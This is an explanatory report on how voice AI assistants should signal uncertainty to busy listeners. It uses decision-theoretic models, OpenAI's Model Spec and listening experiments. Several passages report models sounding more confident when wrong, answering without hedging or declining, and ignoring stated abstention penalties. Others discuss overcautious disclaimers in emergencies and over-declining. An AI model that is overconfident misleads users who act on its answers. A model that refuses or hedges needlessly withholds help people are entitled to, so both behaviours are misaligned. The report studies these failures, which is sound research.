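# How AI assistants should convey uncertainty when users cannot inspect the answer

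## What changes when an answer is heard and cannot be checked

People use voice assistants while they drive, cook or work with their hands, so they often hear an answer when they have no good way to check it. An assistant that may be wrong can answer plainly, add a word of doubt, ask a question, give a reason, shorten the answer, postpone it or give none. Designers have limited evidence for choosing among these options. Researchers have run many experiments on how people react to expressions of doubt, but mostly with participants who had nothing else to do. They have also run many on how talking distracts drivers, but most of these did not vary whether the answer was right or how sure it sounded.

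Suppose a cook finds a jar of tomato sauce two months past its date and asks whether it is safe to use. On a phone, an invented answer might read:

> Probably fine, but only if the jar was still sealed. Source: *Storing food in jars*, national food agency.

The cook can read this at a glance, look back at "only if", and tap the source. If the phone is across the kitchen and the cook's hands are wet, the cook instead hears the assistant say, "It's probably fine, but only if the jar was still sealed, according to the national food agency." At an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, that takes roughly seven seconds. A cook who twists off the lid on hearing "probably fine" hears the condition too late, because it is hard to tell from an open jar whether the seal had held.

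The wording has hardly changed, but the cook has lost most of the ways to check the answer. The cook cannot reread it or skim ahead to see whether a condition is coming. The link has become the name of an agency, which sounds reassuring but gives the cook nothing to open. A longer answer would also lose its layout. A screen can show the advice for opened and unopened jars side by side, while speech has to give one after the other. In a voice-only setting like this one, the user hears the answer and has no usable screen.

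### Listening and reading

Readers can slow down at the hard part of an answer and glance back, often without noticing that they do it. Listeners hear the words once, in one order and at one speed, so they have to keep whatever they need later in working memory, the small short-term store that people use to hold a phone number while they dial it. A conditional answer relies heavily on working memory. The cook has to treat "probably fine" as provisional until the condition comes, connect the two, and then remember the condition long enough to look at the lid.

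Listeners can ask for a repeat, but that takes another exchange, and a language model may phrase the second version differently, with a stronger hedge or none.

Doing another task while listening makes this worse, because the listener can miss a hedge without noticing. When speech runs at 150 words a minute, a cook distracted by a spitting pan for one second misses two or three words. If the assistant says "It's probably fine, but only if…" and the cook misses "fine", the gap is obvious and the cook asks again. A cook who misses "probably" instead hears "It's fine, but only if…", which sounds more confident and gives no sign that a word is missing. A reader interrupted by the pan can find the line again.

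That argument is based on sentence structure, and it doesn't establish how often listeners lose a hedge. Experimenters have studied how well people accept right answers and reject wrong ones by ear, and how much mental effort talking takes away from driving, but they have seldom studied both at once.

### How the assistant produces its answer

Developers can build a voice assistant as a chain of three programs. A speech recogniser turns the sound into text, a language model writes an answer, and a speech synthesiser reads the answer aloud. LiveKit, a company that makes software for voice agents, calls the chain the right default for most products. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* recommends it where developers want to inspect the text between stages, for instance to run policy checks before any speech comes out. Developers could also check for a missing caveat at that point, since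 a program can search text far more easily than sound.

Information is lost when a voice assistant converts speech to text and text back to speech. *Hearing Between the Lines* (2026), a paper on evaluating spoken AI answers, lists the known weaknesses of this process as delay, recognition errors that carry through to later steps, and poor access to how the user spoke. If the cook's voice rises doubtfully on "unopened?", an ordinary transcript records only the word and perhaps a question mark. Converting the answer to speech loses information too. Links and tables have no spoken equivalent, and unless developers mark up the text, the synthesiser is unlikely to read "probably" any differently from the words around it.

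The alternative is a single speech-to-speech model, which takes in sound and produces sound, and could in principle detect hesitation in a question and convey hesitation in its reply. The evidence on listening is less encouraging so far. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared two speech models, Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, with chains built on the same underlying language models. Ultravox behaved almost exactly like its chain, but Qwen2-Audio behaved quite differently from its own. The chains did better in background noise, which matters in kitchens and cars. The speech models retained information about how people spoke but did not use it, which the paper attributes more to their training than to their design. Both models are openly available, and the results may not apply to the newest commercial ones.

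Voice assistants now include models that listen and speak at the same time, which engineers call full duplex. OpenAI released one to developers in September 2026. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* describes how the model hands deeper reasoning to other models while the conversation continues. Users can interrupt naturally, but a cook who interrupts after "probably fine" never hears the caveat that follows. A hedge can also be lost in the handover, because it reaches the user only if the speaking model conveys what the backend model wrote.

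### Misheard, misunderstood or wrong

The cook may get a bad answer for three reasons. The assistant may have misheard "unopened" as "opened" over the noise of the extractor fan. It may have heard the words correctly but misunderstood them, answering a question about safety as if it were about taste. Ordinary language makes such misunderstandings easy. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how people and language models express doubt, gives the example "she didn't make it", which can mean that she failed to finish a race or that someone else made a vase. Or the assistant may hear and understand the question but have its facts about tomato sauce wrong.

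Users with a screen can often read a transcript of their question and notice if the assistant misheard it. Without a transcript, they can only judge from the answer, and an accurate answer to the wrong question can sound sensible.

Mishearings and false beliefs also need different remedies. A confirmation question, such as "Is the jar unopened?", checks that the assistant heard or understood the request. It catches a mishearing and some misunderstandings, but not a false belief about shelf life, because the cook says yes and gets the same false answer. A hedge such as "probably" gives the cook reason to doubt the claim about sauce, but no hint that the assistant may have answered about another jar. As a compromise, the assistant can repeat the key word in its answer ("An unopened jar is probably fine"), which lets the cook catch a mishearing without an extra exchange.

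The errors also compound. If a slip at any stage spoils the answer, then

P(right answer) = P(heard) × P(understood, given heard) × P(facts right, given both).

With invented values of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.90, the product is about 0.81. If a language model receives only the transcript and reports 90% confidence, that figure may be accurate for the model's own facts, but the cook should still put the chance of a right answer nine points lower. In a chain, nobody corrects for this unless developers pass the recogniser's uncertainty along.

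OpenAI advises developers to test speech recognition with different accents, background noise, names and numbers, to check that the user's intent is preserved, and to verify that spoken confirmations match completed actions. The list covers the stages of a voice interaction well, but it doesn't include a test of whether an answer sounds as sure as it should.

### Calibration and the ways of stating doubt

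That missing property is calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often answers are right. Ulmer and colleagues give the standard definition. Write ŷ for the model's answer, y for the correct one and p̂ for the model's confidence. The model is calibrated if

P(ŷ = y | p̂) = p̂,

so that of all the answers given with confidence 0.45, 45 in 100 turn out right. Calibration is a modest virtue. An assistant that is right 60% of the time and attaches "60%" to every answer meets the definition, and its users still have no idea which answers to reject.

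An assistant can state its confidence as a number, in words, or through tone. Ulmer and colleagues point out that people take round figures such as 65% as approximations and may read more precision into 52% than the speaker has. Some listeners also have trouble understanding percentages. Words are even less precise. In the studies that the survey reviews, "possible" stood for probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. The meaning also varied with the stakes, as people took "possible" to mean a higher probability when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. Because people also hedge to be polite, a listener may mistake an assistant's expression of doubt for courtesy.

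A voice assistant can convey uncertainty through its tone, using prosody (the pitch, speed, loudness and pausing of speech). This adds few words, which suits a busy listener, but the tone can contradict the words, as when the assistant says it isn't sure in a brisk, even voice.

None of these helps if the model's underlying confidence is poorly calibrated. When Ulmer and colleagues examined text from five commercial language models, they found calibration errors of up to 44%. In some cases the models sounded more confident when they were wrong than when they were right, so a user who heeded their hedges would do worse than one who ignored them. The survey also cites a March 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review* in which ChatGPT misidentified news articles 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. Models have improved a great deal since, so these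 figures are more useful as examples of the failure than as estimates of how common it is now.

Doubt can also change what the assistant does. For the jar of sauce, the main possibilities sound like this:

| Response | What the cook hears |
|---|---|
| Plain answer | "Yes, it's fine." |
| Hedge | "It's probably fine." |
| Caveat | "It's fine, but only if the jar was sealed." |
| Confirmation question | "Is the jar unopened?" |
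| Defer | "Leave it closed for now. The storage advice is on your phone." |
| Decline | "I can't judge that. Please go by the label." |

A hedge marks the answer as less than certain and leaves the cook to decide what to do. A caveat states a condition or limit, which is often more useful because the cook can look at a lid but can do very little with "probably". Deferring postpones the answer, or its detail, to a moment or a screen where the user can attend to it. This works only if waiting does no harm and the user comes back. An assistant that declines gives no answer, or sends the user to a person, a label or an instrument. Any of these can convey too little doubt, which invites overreliance (acting on a wrong answer that the user should have rejected), or so much doubt that the cook throws away good sauce.

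### Where people use these assistants in late 2026

In 2026 Apple began allowing chatbot apps on CarPlay, its system for running iPhone apps on a car's display. *iOS 26.4 adds a new category of CarPlay apps* (9to5Mac, 2026) reported the change in February. By early September there were five such apps: ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Meta AI and Claude (Hall, 2026, *CarPlay now works with five major chatbot apps*). *Which major chatbot apps work with CarPlay?* (Espósito, 2026) recommends them to drivers for company on solo trips and for advice on what to do on arrival. Microsoft's Copilot followed, and on 11 November Google added its Gemini app with Gemini Live, its mode for spoken conversation. *Talk it through with Gemini, now on Apple CarPlay* (Daryanani, 2026) promotes it for brainstorming, daily briefings and catching up on an inbox. A driver who hears a summary of a long email thread is in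 much the same position as the cook, because the driver cannot see the original.

In the car, assistants answer without text on the screen partly because of platform policy. iDrop News' *iOS 26.4 Opens CarPlay to ChatGPT and Gemini* reports that Apple tells developers "don't show text or imagery in response to queries", to limit distraction. Apps may still show a few action buttons or a small map of nearby places. In Apple's *Clarification and disambiguation in voice-only mode*, a developer asked whether an assistant had to rely on speech alone to clarify a request, and an engineer replied that apps could show predefined screens with text and an image for that purpose. So a driver may get some visual help with a confirmation question, but can only hear the answer itself and any caveats.

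At home, people may use the same assistant with or without a display. *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* (Hively, 2026) lists Echo speakers and displays, tablets, a phone app and the web as ways to reach Alexa+, Amazon's generative AI assistant. The new devices Amazon (2026) announced in late October range from the small Echo Dot speaker to a 16-inch display. A user with only a speaker may therefore hear an answer written for a display.

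Some of the tools for deferring already exist. Oberoi (2026), in *Google brings the standalone Gemini app and Gemini Live to Apple CarPlay*, explains that Gemini conversations sync between car and phone, so a driver can return to an exchange after parking. Choosing when to defer is harder. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT in CarPlay* notes that ChatGPT cannot access maps, vehicle information or live location there, so it has no data from the car to show whether the person asking is parked or merging onto a motorway.

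## When to answer plainly, hedge, ask, defer or decline

An assistant that cannot tell whether a driver is parked or merging still has to choose a response. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, can compare the options by estimating what each is worth to the user on average and picking the highest. The estimates will be rough, but unlike a focus on accuracy, they account for the burden of checking an answer, which matters as much as the chance that it is wrong.

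### Comparing a plain answer with a hedge

Let p be the chance that the answer is right. A user who acts on a right answer gains G, and a user who acts on a wrong one loses L. If the assistant answers plainly and the user acts, the average result is

plain answer = pG − (1 − p)L.

A hedge may prompt the user to check first. The check costs k in time, effort or danger, and the hedge itself costs h, the extra attention it takes to hear and interpret. If the check always catches a wrong answer, the user keeps the gain from right answers, avoids the loss from wrong ones and pays both costs every time:

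hedge and check = pG − k − h.

Declining leaves users roughly where they started, so it is worth about 0.

Since pG appears in both expressions, it cancels, and the hedge beats the plain answer when

(1 − p)L > k + h.

The left side is the expected loss from errors, and the right side is the burden of avoiding that loss. The usefulness of the answer no longer appears in this comparison, but it still affects whether the assistant should answer at all, because a plain answer is better than declining only when p is above L / (G + L).

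These three invented questions assume an assistant that is right 90% of the time, with G = 1. A cook asks whether chicken is done. A mistake could cause food poisoning (L = 20), and checking is easy (k = 0.2, h = 0.1). The same cook asks what to use instead of tarragon (L = 0.5). A driver asks which exit to take. A mistake means a detour (L = 2), but checking means picking up a phone while driving at speed (k = 5, h = 0.1).

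| Question | Plain answer | Hedge and check | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the chicken done? | −1.1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| What can replace tarragon? | 0.85 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Which exit? | 0.7 | −4.2 | 0 |

For the chicken, a plain answer has an expected loss of 2, compared with 0.3 for hedging and checking. A plain answer is worse than none, and it would beat the hedge only if the assistant were right more than 98.5% of the time. Since the check settles the question by itself, the assistant could skip its opinion and just say, "Push a thermometer into the thickest part."

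For the tarragon question, the expected loss is 0.05, which is less than the loss from just listening to the hedge. The driver's expected loss is only 0.2, while a hedge that leads the driver to pick up the phone gives the worst result in the table. Because p is 0.9 for all three questions, an assistant that hedges based only on its own confidence would treat them all the same way, which would be wrong for at least one of them.

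### When the user cannot check

A user who cannot check a hedged answer either acts on it or holds back. Acting on it is worth pG − (1 − p)L − h, which is the value of a plain answer minus h, the small loss in value from hedging. Holding back is worth −h, slightly less than if the assistant had declined. So if the assistant knows everything relevant that the user knows, either answering plainly or declining is always better than hedging. A hedge helps only if it leads the user to a choice that the assistant could not have made for them.

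That can happen when users know their own stakes and the assistant doesn't. Suppose one cook in fifty who asks about a substitute is feeding a guest with a severe allergy, so a wrong answer has a value of −100. For that cook, a plain answer is worth 0.9 − 10 = −9.1. If a hedge makes only those cooks hold back, it avoids a loss of 9.1 for one cook in fifty, or about 0.18 per cook, which is more than the 0.1 that hedging loses. A caveat that names the allergy would probably do better, because those cooks would see why to hold back and everyone else could dismiss it at once.

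A hedge can also prompt an easy precaution. A driver who hears "I think it's exit 12" may watch the signs more closely. If that halves the loss from a wrong exit, from 2 to 1, the hedge reduces the average loss by 0.1. The attention it takes up is also a loss of 0.1, so on these numbers the hedge makes no net difference.

Real listeners vary, and some will ignore a hedge even when they could check. If a share c of them check and the rest act anyway, the hedge improves on the plain answer by

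c[(1 − p)L − k] − h.

If c is the share of people who act on the hedge, its net benefit for the chicken is 1.8c − 0.1, which is positive when more than one cook in eighteen uses a thermometer because of it. For the driver it is −4.8c − 0.1, so the hedge does more harm as more drivers act on it. Finding the true value of c requires experiments on how listeners react to hedges.

### Deferring the answer

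Deferral trades some of the gain for a cheaper check. Let d be the share of the gain that survives the wait, including the risk that the user forgets to come back, and let k′ be the cost of checking later. Then

defer = dpG − k′.

For the motorway exit, d is zero, because the driver will have passed it. Now suppose the driver asks whether a hotel allows free cancellation, and a wrong answer would lose 5. A plain answer is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If waiting until the car is parked preserves 90% of the gain, and checking then subtracts 0.2, deferral is worth 0.81 − 0.2 = 0.61. Deferral stops being worthwhile if the cancellation deadline is ten minutes away.

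The attention burden h also changes from moment to moment, so a sentence that is harmless on an empty road may distract a driver too much at a junction. Driving experiments on timing give some evidence of how large that difference is.

### What the formula leaves out

The least reliable input is p, the probability that the answer is right, which has to account for mishearing as well as wrong facts. If p is 81%, as in the jar example, the value of a plain answer to the driver falls from 0.7 to 0.43, but it is still the best option. The value of a plain answer also falls in the chicken example.

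Declining isn't always worth zero either. A driver who gets no answer has to guess. A guess that is right half the time is worth 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so an assistant that is quite unsure can still do better by answering.

The formula also treats each answer as a single event, although people use the same assistant for months. A user who hears "probably" on every answer will probably stop noticing it, which lowers c when the chicken really is raw. Confident mistakes may also gradually lead users to stop asking. Some of the losses fall on other people, as when a driver looks down at a phone. Users may also reasonably want to know that an answer is uncertain even if knowing this changes nothing now, because they might repeat the answer to others later.

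### Choosing a confirmation question

An assistant that may have misheard can also ask the user. In *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty*, Paek and Horvitz (2013) describe a method for deciding when to ask. They built it into two prototypes at Microsoft, a receptionist and a program for controlling slide presentations by voice.

The method starts by estimating where a conversation may have gone wrong. The user may not be talking to the system at all, the system may have failed to identify the words, it may have missed the intention behind them, or the two may be engaged in different activities. A Bayesian network, which links variables by probabilities, combines the evidence, including the speech recogniser's confidence and a camera's estimate of where the user is looking. The result is a probability for each state s, meaning either that all is well or that one of these failures has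 occurred. The system then scores every available action a by its expected utility,

EU(a) = Σ P(s | evidence) × U(a, s),

and takes the action with the highest score. U(a, s) is how good the action would be in that state, a figure that designers can obtain from users through experiments or by asking them directly.

In one exchange, a visitor asked the automated receptionist to contact Fred Smith, and the speech recogniser garbled the second half of the request. The receptionist still rated a visit as by far the most likely goal and said it would call Smith right away. Asking the visitor to repeat the sentence would have fixed the transcript without changing what the receptionist did next.

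If Paek and Horvitz's system decides to ask a question, it chooses which one by calculating the value of information, which is how much having a further fact would improve its next decision on average. When the signal is poor, the most useful fact may be whether other people have entered the room. The system also records its failures, so if a user repeatedly corrects its guesses, it becomes less likely to assume it has identified the user's goal.

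The same reasoning fits the notation above. Let m be the chance of a mishearing and q the cost of a question that would always catch it, and assume the assistant has its facts right. Going ahead is worth (1 − m)G − mL, while asking is worth G − q. So the assistant should ask when

m(G + L) > q.

With m = 0.05 and q = 0.3, the chicken question scores 1.05, well above the threshold for asking a clarifying question, and the tarragon question scores 0.075, well below it. The exit question scores 0.15, which is also below the threshold, so the assistant should answer the driver without asking anything first.

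Older spoken dialogue systems, such as telephone lines for booking flights, could confirm what a caller had said in two ways. In an explicit confirmation, the system asks, "Did you say Boston?" In an implicit confirmation, it includes its guess in the next question, such as "What time would you like to leave for Boston?", and relies on the caller to object if the guess is wrong. A common design used the speech recogniser's confidence to choose between them. It confirmed implicitly when confidence was fairly high, confirmed explicitly when the guess was doubtful, and asked the caller to repeat when confidence was very low.

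Implicit confirmation takes less time, but it works only if the user notices the wrong word, and a cook watching a pan may not. An explicit question is harder to miss because the conversation stops until the user replies, but this also makes it more intrusive. It therefore suits high-stakes or irreversible steps, such as sending a message, better than routine questions.

The wording of a question can also reveal which kind of error the assistant suspects. Paek and Horvitz contrast a general check ("You want a shuttle, right?") with one that admits the assistant may have misheard ("I'm not sure if I heard you correctly; did you want a shuttle?"). The longer version takes more attention, but from it the user learns to speak up instead of rephrasing. *Embrace your incompetence! Designing appropriate CUI communication through an ecological approach* (Becker, Doyle and Edwards, 2022) argues for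 this sort of openness and criticizes vague messages, such as Siri's "I'm sorry I don't know that one", for leaving users unable to tell what went wrong.

### OpenAI's written rules

OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how it wants its models to behave. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) tells the model to express uncertainty whenever this "would (or should) influence the user's behavior", with more emphasis when the model is less sure or a mistake could do more harm. This guidance is close to the formula, which also depends on p, L and whether the user will act differently, but it does not include k, the effort of checking.

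OpenAI's advice on wording suits speech fairly well. The model should use everyday phrases such as "I think" or "if my information is up to date", round off uncertain numbers, and avoid percentages unless the user or developer asks for them. It should leave out uncertain details that the answer doesn't need, which also removes the need to hedge them. OpenAI also warns that excessive hedging is inefficient and may be condescending.

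Under the Spec, a model should decide whether to ask a clarifying question by weighing the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of being asked, an approach similar to Paek and Horvitz's. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should assume the one in New York, name it in the answer, and offer to switch, which amounts to implicit confirmation. If the user asks for the roster of the Giants, the model should ask which team, unless it already knows which one the user supports.

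The section on voice is less detailed. OpenAI asks for conversational answers of reasonable length, direct replies to clear questions, and a short overview in place of a long list. After an accidental interruption, the model should resume where it stopped, so it can still deliver a caveat it hadn't reached. But the section has no advice on how to express uncertainty aloud or what to do when the listener is busy. In one example, the user is walking a dog and talking to a neighbour, but the example shows only that the model shouldn't repeat these details back.

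The general advice on uncertainty also lets the model put a qualifier either near the doubtful claim or at the end of the response. Both can work on a screen, but a cook who hears "probably fine" may open the jar before hearing a qualifier at the end.

OpenAI has since revised the Spec, and reorganised it on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes five organising values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), that value includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, so the basic duty remains. It is less clear that the more detailed guidance still applies. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, reports that OpenAI removed most of the detailed style rules and wants style to depend more on users'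 preferences. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new Spec with an older version and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. Still, the specific advice on voice and the ranking of outcomes discussed below come from the October 2025 text, and developers shouldn't assume that either is current.

### Testing OpenAI's ranking of outcomes

The October 2025 Spec also ranks the possible responses to a question, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This order seems obvious for a reader at a desk. We can use the earlier values to test whether it holds for the cook with the chicken and the driver looking for an exit.

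| Outcome, in OpenAI's order | Cook checks | Cook can't check, acts anyway | Cook can't check, holds back | Driver checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hedged and right | 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.1 | −4.1 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged and wrong | −0.3 | −20.1 | −0.1 | −5.1 |
| Confident and wrong | −20 | −20 | −20 | −2 |

The ranking holds when the cook can check the answer. If the cook can't check and acts anyway, the bottom two outcomes swap places, because the hedge took up attention and prevented nothing. If the cook can't check and holds back, the hedged right answer ranks just below no answer, because the cook loses the benefit of a correct reply.

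The driver's column differs most from OpenAI's ranking. A hedged right answer that sends the driver to the phone is worse than a confident wrong one, because glancing at the phone is more dangerous than taking a detour. The ranking therefore assumes that listeners can use the hedge to tell right answers from wrong ones without too much effort or risk. That assumption is reasonable for text chat, where much of the use of OpenAI's models takes place, but not for a moving car.

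A ranking also doesn't determine when a model should answer. The order is the same for the chicken and tarragon questions, but a model needs 95% confidence about chicken before a plain answer is better than no answer, and only 33% about tarragon. OpenAI partly addresses this by separately advising more caution when stakes are high.

### Anthropic's approach, and whether models follow the rules

Mowshowitz says Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models emphasises character and virtue, whereas OpenAI's Spec relies on principles and rules of action. An outsider testing a voice assistant can check a rule about when to hedge against a formula, as above, but has to judge a trait such as honesty from the model's behaviour across many situations.

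OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" its new Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). In OpenAI's tests of compliance with the whole Spec, GPT-4o scored 72%, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The faster Instant versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.3 scored 82% and 84%, which may be the better guide for voice products, which have to reply quickly. These scores are averages over every kind of rule, so compliance on hedging could be higher or lower.

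Outside researchers found similar gaps in older models. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) generated test prompts for each statement in a developer's published principles, then had the developer's model judge its own answers. Anthropic's model met the company's 2023 principles 82% of the time, while OpenAI's model scored 76% and Google's 64%.

One failure in that study reflects a flaw in the rule more than in the models. OpenAI's rules at the time told models to disclaim expertise and give only generic advice when someone was in imminent danger. Several models instead explained how to perform CPR, and the judges marked them down for it. Ahmed and colleagues side with the models, since CPR could save the person. A bystander doing chest compressions can hardly use a screen. For that listener, a disclaimer takes up time and a refusal does serious harm.

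### Do models respond to stated costs?

Since written rules about caution leave so much to judgement, a developer might instead tell the model the penalty for a wrong answer and let it work out when to decline. In a method proposed by Kalai and colleagues, the prompt specifies a score of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer and t for declining, so the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds t. On a scale where a right answer gains 1 point and declining scores 0, thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 correspond to losing 1, 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer.

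Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on twelve versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using short factual questions. As the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the share of questions the models declined fell slightly, from 24% to 19%, when it should have risen. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" pushed the share above 90% at every threshold, so the models were responding to the wording rather than the stakes.

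Poor self-knowledge cannot be the whole explanation. The models almost entirely ignored the threshold for answering even when Moon showed them a candidate answer, told them the probability that it was right, and asked whether to give it. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

Moon also found that asking for brief answers made models decline less often, which should worry anyone who builds voice products. At a threshold of 0.75, adding an instruction to be brief cut the share of questions that the models declined from 20% to 9%. One model that Moon had trained specifically to decline according to the threshold answered only 1% of questions at 0.75, but more than 93% after the line "Keep your reply to a few words" was added. Voice assistants need short replies, so developers ask for them in the prompt. If larger models behave the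 same way, that request could remove much of the caution the rest of the prompt was meant to create.

Larger models seem to respond to stated penalties, though not enough. Moon reports that the four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' test declined more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored worse than if they had declined every question.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) had more success with a fuller prompt in *I-CALM*. They asked the model for a confidence score, gave it principles such as not making assumptions without evidence, and told it the rewards would be 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". Without this prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of a set of obscure factual questions and got 53% of its answers wrong. With the prompt, it answered 56% and got 36% of those wrong. This is an improvement, but those rewards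 make answering worthwhile only above 70% confidence, so a well-calibrated model following them would have got less than 30% of its answers wrong.

The reward for declining had the strongest influence of anything in the prompt. Simply telling models to say "I don't know" when unsure had less consistent effects. With that instruction, GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions and a small Llama model answered almost none. Declining that often is safe but would frustrate users.

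A developer can also have a separate program, rather than the model, decide whether to give an answer. The program estimates the chance that a finished answer is right and blocks it if the estimate is below the threshold for that kind of question. When Moon tried this, the share of questions answered fell as it should, from 46% at a threshold of 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. But the estimates depended on the questions used to calibrate them. After calibration on one set of trivia, the program let through too many wrong answers on a set about more obscure subjects. The program also needs an extra query to the model for each answer, which causes a pause in spoken conversation.

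## Listening experiments on what the assistant says

Even if a separate program blocks the most doubtful answers, some wrong ones will get through, and the user has to catch them. What the assistant says alongside an answer can make that easier or harder. Most experiments on this used text on a screen, but González, Bansal and colleagues (2020) used speech in *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*. They measured error detection, the user's ability to accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

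### Spoken confidence and spoken evidence

The researchers recruited 525 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and assigned 75 to each of seven conditions. Each participant judged 40 answers from an assistant called Norby, which searched Wikipedia. The questions came from real Google searches, such as how many seasons of the television series *Marco Polo* there are. Half of Norby's answers were wrong. Participants earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer, lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for rejecting an answer. They were allowed to replay the audio but not to look anything up.

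Five groups heard Norby's answers. One heard only the answer. Another also heard a confidence figure, such as "I am 41 percent confident that the answer is two", which the researchers had calibrated beforehand. The other three heard the answer with the figure and then evidence, which was a sentence from Wikipedia, the longer passage around it, or a summary of the passage that the researchers wrote to be as long as the sentence. Two other groups read the sentence or the passage on a screen, along with the confidence figure.

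| What participants received | Correct decisions | Median seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| Heard the answer only | 57.2% | 10.2 |
| Heard the answer and confidence | 68.1% | 9.4 |
| Heard confidence and a summary | 71.3% | 24.4 |
| Heard confidence and one sentence | 75.6% | 24.3 |
| Heard confidence and a long passage | 70.4% | 44.9 |
| Read confidence and one sentence | 74.7% | 10.4 |
| Read confidence and a long passage | 77.6% | 16.1 |

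The confidence figure raised accuracy by 11 points and took no extra time overall, because participants decided faster. The evidence sentence added another 7.5 points, but also about 15 seconds per question. Over 100 questions, a listener would spend an extra 25 minutes to make seven or eight more correct decisions. That may suit a cook waiting for water to boil, but it is a lot of extra listening for someone who is driving.

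The long passage worked much better on a screen than aloud. Participants who read it finished in about a third of the time and made more correct decisions than those who heard it. Those who heard it did not do significantly better than those who heard only the confidence figure. Nearly 65% of listeners called the passage too long, while more than 85% of readers thought the length was right. Readers did slightly better with the passage than with the sentence, but that difference could be due to chance.

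The summary lasted as long as the sentence, but its advantage over the confidence figure could be due to chance (p = 0.4). González and colleagues attribute this weak result to the summary's density. For *Marco Polo*, the sentence reported that Netflix had cancelled the series after two seasons. The summary also mentioned a loss of 200 million dollars, which listeners had to take in and then discard because it had no bearing on the number of seasons. The researchers cite a theory of working memory in which mental effort depends on how much people have to process in a given time, as well as on how long they listen. Participants' comments fit this explanation: among those who gave usable feedback, 52% of the summary group wanted shorter responses, compared with 22% of the sentence group. But the researchers did not measure mental effort directly, and listeners may instead have found the quoted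 sentence easier to judge than the paraphrased summary.

### When evidence misleads

With the sentence, the best of the spoken explanations, listeners still accepted 34% of the wrong answers, down from 40% with the confidence figure alone. The summary and the long passage did not significantly reduce that share. The sentence helped somewhat more with right answers. Based on the accuracy figures, listeners accepted about 85% of those, up from 76%.

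One question was who the patron saint of adoptive parents is. Norby answered Saint Anthony of Padua and quoted a sentence that described him as a Portuguese priest and friar. The sentence has nothing to do with adoption, but it sounds like support, and people accepted the answer. Plausible evidence that did not address the question accounted for 60 to 65% of participants' errors in each condition with evidence.

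Norby had also told them it was only 37% confident. At that level, accepting the answer loses about 4 cents on average (0.37 × 15 − 0.63 × 15), so anyone who followed the figure would have rejected it. The people who accepted seem to have given the evidence more weight than the stated doubt.

In another 30 to 35% of errors, the evidence repeated words from the question. For example, Norby said that baseball's National League has 30 teams and quoted a sentence beginning "A total of 30 teams play in the National League". The rest of the sentence included the American League and gave each league 15 teams. Largely the same questions misled people in every condition, including the two on a screen, so listening can't be the main cause, although a listener could easily decide before hearing the rest of the sentence.

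Evidence would probably mislead people more in ordinary use than it did in the experiment. The researchers had removed questions that Norby answered correctly but with irrelevant evidence, so irrelevant evidence was a more reliable sign of a wrong answer than it would normally be.

### Attentive listeners and a weak assistant

González and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that one relevant sentence helps an attentive listener and that a long passage adds little. But the participants had no other task, so it doesn't show what happens when the listener is also merging onto a motorway. Anything longer than a few words would presumably work less well then, and the ranking might change. If attention lapses during the 15 seconds of evidence, the sentence might no longer help more than the confidence figure.

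Participants also judged answers to other people's questions. Someone who asks how long a drive will take often has a rough idea of the answer and would notice an absurd one. But few participants are likely to have known or cared much about the topic of another question, the patron saint of adoptive parents.

Norby was also far weaker than the assistants of 2026. It could only pick out a short phrase from Wikipedia, and the researchers chose questions on which it was wrong half the time. Suppose a better assistant is right 95% of the time, but listeners respond exactly as they did to the evidence sentence. Out of 100 answers, they would reject about three of the five wrong ones and 14 of the 95 right ones. They would make 84 correct decisions, compared with 95 for someone who accepted every answer.

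Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the stakes. With the earlier values for undercooked chicken, rejecting three wrong answers avoids a loss of 60, and rejecting 14 right ones gives up a gain of 14. For the tarragon substitute, rejecting the same numbers of answers avoids a loss of only 1.5 and gives up the same gain. In practice, users would learn that the assistant is usually right and accept more of its answers, including wrong ones, a problem examined in experiments on imperfect aids.

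### Hedging words on a screen

Norby expressed doubt as a percentage, but most assistants use words. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested written hedges on 404 people, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web. One group worked without AI. The others saw answers, half of them wrong, based on the output of Microsoft's Copilot from July 2023. For two of these groups, the researchers added a hedge to a random half of the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems like…") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems like…").

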